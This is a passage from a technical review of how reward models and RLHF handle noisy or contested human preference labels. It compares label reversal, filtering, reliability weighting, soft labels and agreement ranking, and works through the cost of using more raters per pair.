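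Some of these labels are plainly mistakes. In one pair, the worker chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. But the experiment can't show that most of them are mistakes, because Wang and colleagues selected these pairs for having labels that contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on such labels will also contradict that pattern on the validation set, and a model trained on the reversed labels will follow it. The results would be the same if the labels came from a minority of workers with consistent preferences, or from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, the two standards in Anthropic's data. When a model has been trained to favour harmless responses, its scores can make a label that prefers a helpful response to a dangerous request look like an error.

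A later paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tested whether correcting the labels improves the final language model. The four methods tested were reversing the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, adding a margin that pushes scores further apart where preference strength is high, doing both, and replacing hard labels with soft ones based on preference strength. GPT-4 Turbo compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary RLHF, on 100 prompts for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness.

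| Method | Harmlessness (win–tie–loss) | Helpfulness (win–tie–loss) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | – | – | 5.82 |
| Reversed labels | 66–24–10 | 20–60–20 | 6.22 |
| Margin | 22–72–6 | 21–58–21 | 6.11 |
| Reversed labels and margin | 59–35–6 | 28–56–16 | 6.27 |
| Soft labels | 69–24–7 | 24–60–16 | 6.32 |

The gains in harmlessness from reversed and soft labels are far too large to be due to chance, but the gains in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about a quarter of the time, and even a split of 28 to 16 is inconclusive.

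The soft labels in this experiment come from ten reward models, not from counts of how many people preferred each response. If the ten models have an average gap of $\mu$, the soft label is $\sigma(\mu)$, and the loss is smallest when the new reward model also has a gap of $\mu$. The new model therefore learns to copy the average of the ten earlier ones. Averaging models often helps by itself, so some of the gain may have little to do with disagreement between people.

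Another early study, by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), varied the amount of preference noise to examine its effect on the finished language model. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding that ten percentage points more noise can lower a model's win rate by tens of points. It also credits the study with an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. That estimate is not an error rate, because honest differences of opinion also make labels inconsistent.

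Such a large loss may seem to contradict the last section, where random flips left the order of the outputs unchanged. But that result assumed unlimited data. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels shrinks every preference by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, while individual labels stay about as random as before if raters are fairly evenly split. To learn a preference equally well, the reward model then needs about

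$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. Going from no noise to 10% multiplies the requirement by about 1.6. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies it by 2.25, and from 30% to 40% by 4. The same ten points can therefore do little damage to a large, clean dataset and a great deal to a small, noisy one.

### Dropping, weighting and soft labels

These early experiments and most of the later ones discussed here used models that are small by current standards. The later experiments replaced simple filters and reversals with several other ways of treating contested pairs.

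Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model, measure the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and remove the pairs with the smallest gaps. To check whether the gap is related to agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest.

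The paper reports that, for three base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, filtering improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. For reward models, it emphasizes calibrated accuracy, which is the accuracy implied by the size of the model's own score gaps. A model can raise its calibrated accuracy by becoming more confident, without ordering more pairs correctly.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for the filter is weaker. They compare the loss on a single hard label with the expected loss over many raters. For a pair with win rate $p$ and score gap $d$, the squared difference between these losses is $(1-p)^2d^2$. They average the two factors separately and conclude that the difference is smallest for pairs with high win rates. But they also calculate $p$ from $d$, so the factors aren't independent. When $p=\sigma(d)$, the product is largest at a win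 rate of about 78% and zero for an evenly split pair, because the score gap is zero. The argument therefore doesn't justify dropping near-ties, even if dropping them helps in practice.

Because the filter ignores the sign of the gap, it also keeps labels that strongly contradict the first reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues reverse these labels instead.

Weighting keeps every pair but makes contested ones count for less. A recent example is Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It requires several raters per pair and works in four steps:

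1. It estimates the true preference for each pair and each rater's error rates together. A rater who often matches the estimated preferences gets a higher reliability, and reliable raters have more influence on the next round of estimates.
2. It drops the pairs whose most probable true preference is a tie.
3. For each remaining pair, it adds up the reliability behind each output, leaving out raters who called a tie. It then calculates $s=1-H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the split in bits. This is 1 for a unanimous pair and 0 for an even split.
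4. It trains the language model with DPO, multiplying the loss for each pair by $\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(s/\lambda)\right]$, where the developer chooses $\lambda$.

With five equally reliable raters, $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.28 for four to one and 0.03 for three to two. Since $s$ is never negative, the final weight is never below one half, though Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as running from 0 to 1. An evenly split pair therefore always counts at least half as much as a unanimous one, whereas a filter would discard it.

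They also say that the reliability scores don't penalise a rater who happened to get many ambiguous pairs. This is doubtful, because the model gives each rater fixed error rates however hard the pair is. When a pair's true preference is uncertain, part of each vote on it counts as an error.

A weighted hard label still treats one output as the certain winner but gives the pair less influence on training, whereas a soft label limits the gap between the two scores. After a vote of three to two, the soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and rises if the gap grows larger. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the two scores apart when they start out equal (the slope of the loss), for votes by five equally reliable raters.

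| Vote | Hard label | Drop 3–2 pairs | RGPO weight, with λ = 0.5 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3–2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Once the gap reaches 0.41, the soft label for the three-to-two pair produces no gradient, while the weighted hard label still produces a gradient of 0.21, which widens the gap further. Soft labels therefore protect better against overconfidence on pairs where people truly disagree.

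Huang and colleagues presented RGPO at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and report that it outperforms widely used RLHF baselines. RGPO estimates labels, drops ties and applies weights, so an overall improvement wouldn't show how much the weights contribute.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use agreement in another way. Their method puts the pairs themselves in order, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Suppose raters agreed more on pair 1 than on pair 2, and the reward model's score gaps in favour of the preferred outputs are $d_1$ and $d_2$. Training then maximises

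$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The first factor rewards the model for giving pair 1 a positive gap that is also larger than the gap for pair 2. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for pair 2. The method assumes only that a four-to-none vote signals a stronger preference than a three-to-one vote, not that it means any particular win rate. A pair with no information about preference strength can form a group by itself, which gives the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

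Kaufmann and colleagues tested ranking pairs by agreement on MultiPref, where four crowdworkers judged each pair. Across 30 training runs, this method raised the average score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

Other signs of preference strength helped less. Ranking pairs by whether raters called their preference clear or slight gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Ranking by how long raters took to answer didn't help, perhaps because they also had to explain their choices. As a control, the researchers ranked pairs in random order. This didn't improve RewardBench scores, so the gain came from the agreement data and not just from the new loss. They didn't train language models with these reward models, so the experiments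 don't show whether better reward models led to better language models.

### Random noise and opposed groups

Random label flips are unrelated to the content of the outputs, so they don't simulate opposed groups of raters. A group that prefers brief answers, by contrast, consistently votes for the shorter output. Methods that work well against random noise may remove that group's influence.

RE-PO, the method from Cao and colleagues, shows how this can happen. For each label, it estimates the probability $w$ that the label is correct:

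$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)},$$

where $p$ is the current model's probability that the chosen output is really better, and $\eta$ is the rater's estimated reliability. The method then sets the rater's reliability to the average $w$ of that rater's labels and repeats the process. In training, a label with a $w$ of 0.7 acts as a soft label of 70–30.

Consider a rater who always wants the opposite of what the majority wants, and a model that is 90% confident in the majority's choice, so that $p$ is 0.1 for every label from this rater. If the rater's reliability starts at 0.75, $w$ comes out at 0.25. That becomes the rater's new reliability, and the next round gives a $w$ of 0.04. The method now treats each of the rater's votes as a 96% vote for the other output. This is ideal if the rater read the scale upside down. If the rater sincerely wanted something else, training counts their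 votes in favour of what they rejected. (The version that Cao and colleagues use in practice updates reliability gradually, but it moves in the same direction.)

Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that each pair has a noise-free preference, which raters report with errors. They prove that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability under ideal conditions, which include a perfectly calibrated model. Adding RE-PO to four training methods, with two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also report clear gains on MultiPref's human ratings. However, win rates can rise even when results get worse for the minority, because they only measure which model's answers the judge prefers overall.

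Filtering by agreement can favour the majority just as strongly. Suppose 65% of people prefer detailed answers and 35% prefer brief ones, and a different random panel of five judges each of many such pairs. All five prefer the detailed answer 11.6% of the time, and all five prefer the brief one 0.5% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 96% of the remaining labels favour detail. In general, for panels of $m$ raters,

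$$\log\frac{p^m}{(1-p)^m}=m\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so the filter multiplies the learned score gap by the size of the panel. Majority labels from the same panels would favour detail 76% of the time, and soft labels would leave the average at 65%. A developer might think of dropping contested pairs as a neutral way to clean the data, but here it exaggerates the majority's preference more than a majority vote does.

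The experiments differ in where their disagreement came from.

| Study | Source of disagreement or doubt | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Devine | Five runs of GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo's grades |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Several human raters per pair | Held-out human choices, expert ratings and ROUGE |
| Wang and colleagues | Human labels that ten reward models doubted | GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons |
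| Lin and colleagues | Human-labelled pairs with small reward gaps | GPT-4's comparisons |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Four human raters per pair | RewardBench 2 |

Of these five studies, only those by Gooding and Mansoor and by Kaufmann and colleagues sorted the training pairs by how much people actually agreed. Both found that the level of agreement affects what a reward model learns, but neither separated pairs that raters found nearly equal from pairs on which groups of raters had opposing preferences.

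### More raters or more comparisons

With a fixed budget, a developer who wants more raters for each pair has to collect fewer pairs. If every judgment costs the same and new pairs are cheap, collecting one label per pair usually works better than collecting several. Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 judgments and each rater picks the better output 70% of the time, with independent errors. The last column of the table gives the equivalent number of error-free labels, estimated with the formula for random flips.

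| Raters per pair | Pairs | Majority label is right | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 70% | 480 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 78% | 323 |
| 5 | 600 | 84% | 272 |

Majority voting makes each label more accurate, but not enough to make up for the lost pairs. Soft labels would avoid most of this loss because they keep every vote, but the model would still see fewer kinds of prompts and outputs. The calculation assumes the reward model can generalise from one pair to another. If it memorises single labels instead, the extra raters help more.

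Gains from extra raters are similarly modest in real data. For the summarisation data that Gooding and Mansoor used, the original researchers reported 72% agreement between annotators and found that taking the most common answer of three could raise it to 77%, at three times the price. Estimating a pair's win rate precisely is far more expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that if the true rate is between 30% and 70%, measuring it to within ten points takes 28 to 97 judgments, depending on the confidence level required. They consider this unaffordable for a whole dataset and cite it to argue for filtering.

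The experiments that favour repeated judgments don't show whether repetition is the best use of a fixed number of judgments, because they didn't hold that number constant. Kaufmann and colleagues needed 30% fewer pairs, but each pair had four raters. Seventy such pairs take 280 judgments, enough to label 280 different pairs once each. Devine's best model learned from 1,350 prompts, but finding them took 13,570 rankings by GPT-4. Devine does mention the added cost, but the same number of rankings could have covered 13,570 prompts once each, which might have produced a better model than any in the study.

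Repeated judgments make more sense when pairs are scarce or expensive to produce, such as when an expert must write each prompt or read a long report before judging it. They are also the only direct way to find out which pairs people disagree on, and a developer can learn this from a sample of pairs.

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers save money by generating pairs with an obvious difference in quality and labeling them automatically, leaving people to judge the subtle ones. This would lower the measured agreement between raters but make each of their judgments more informative.
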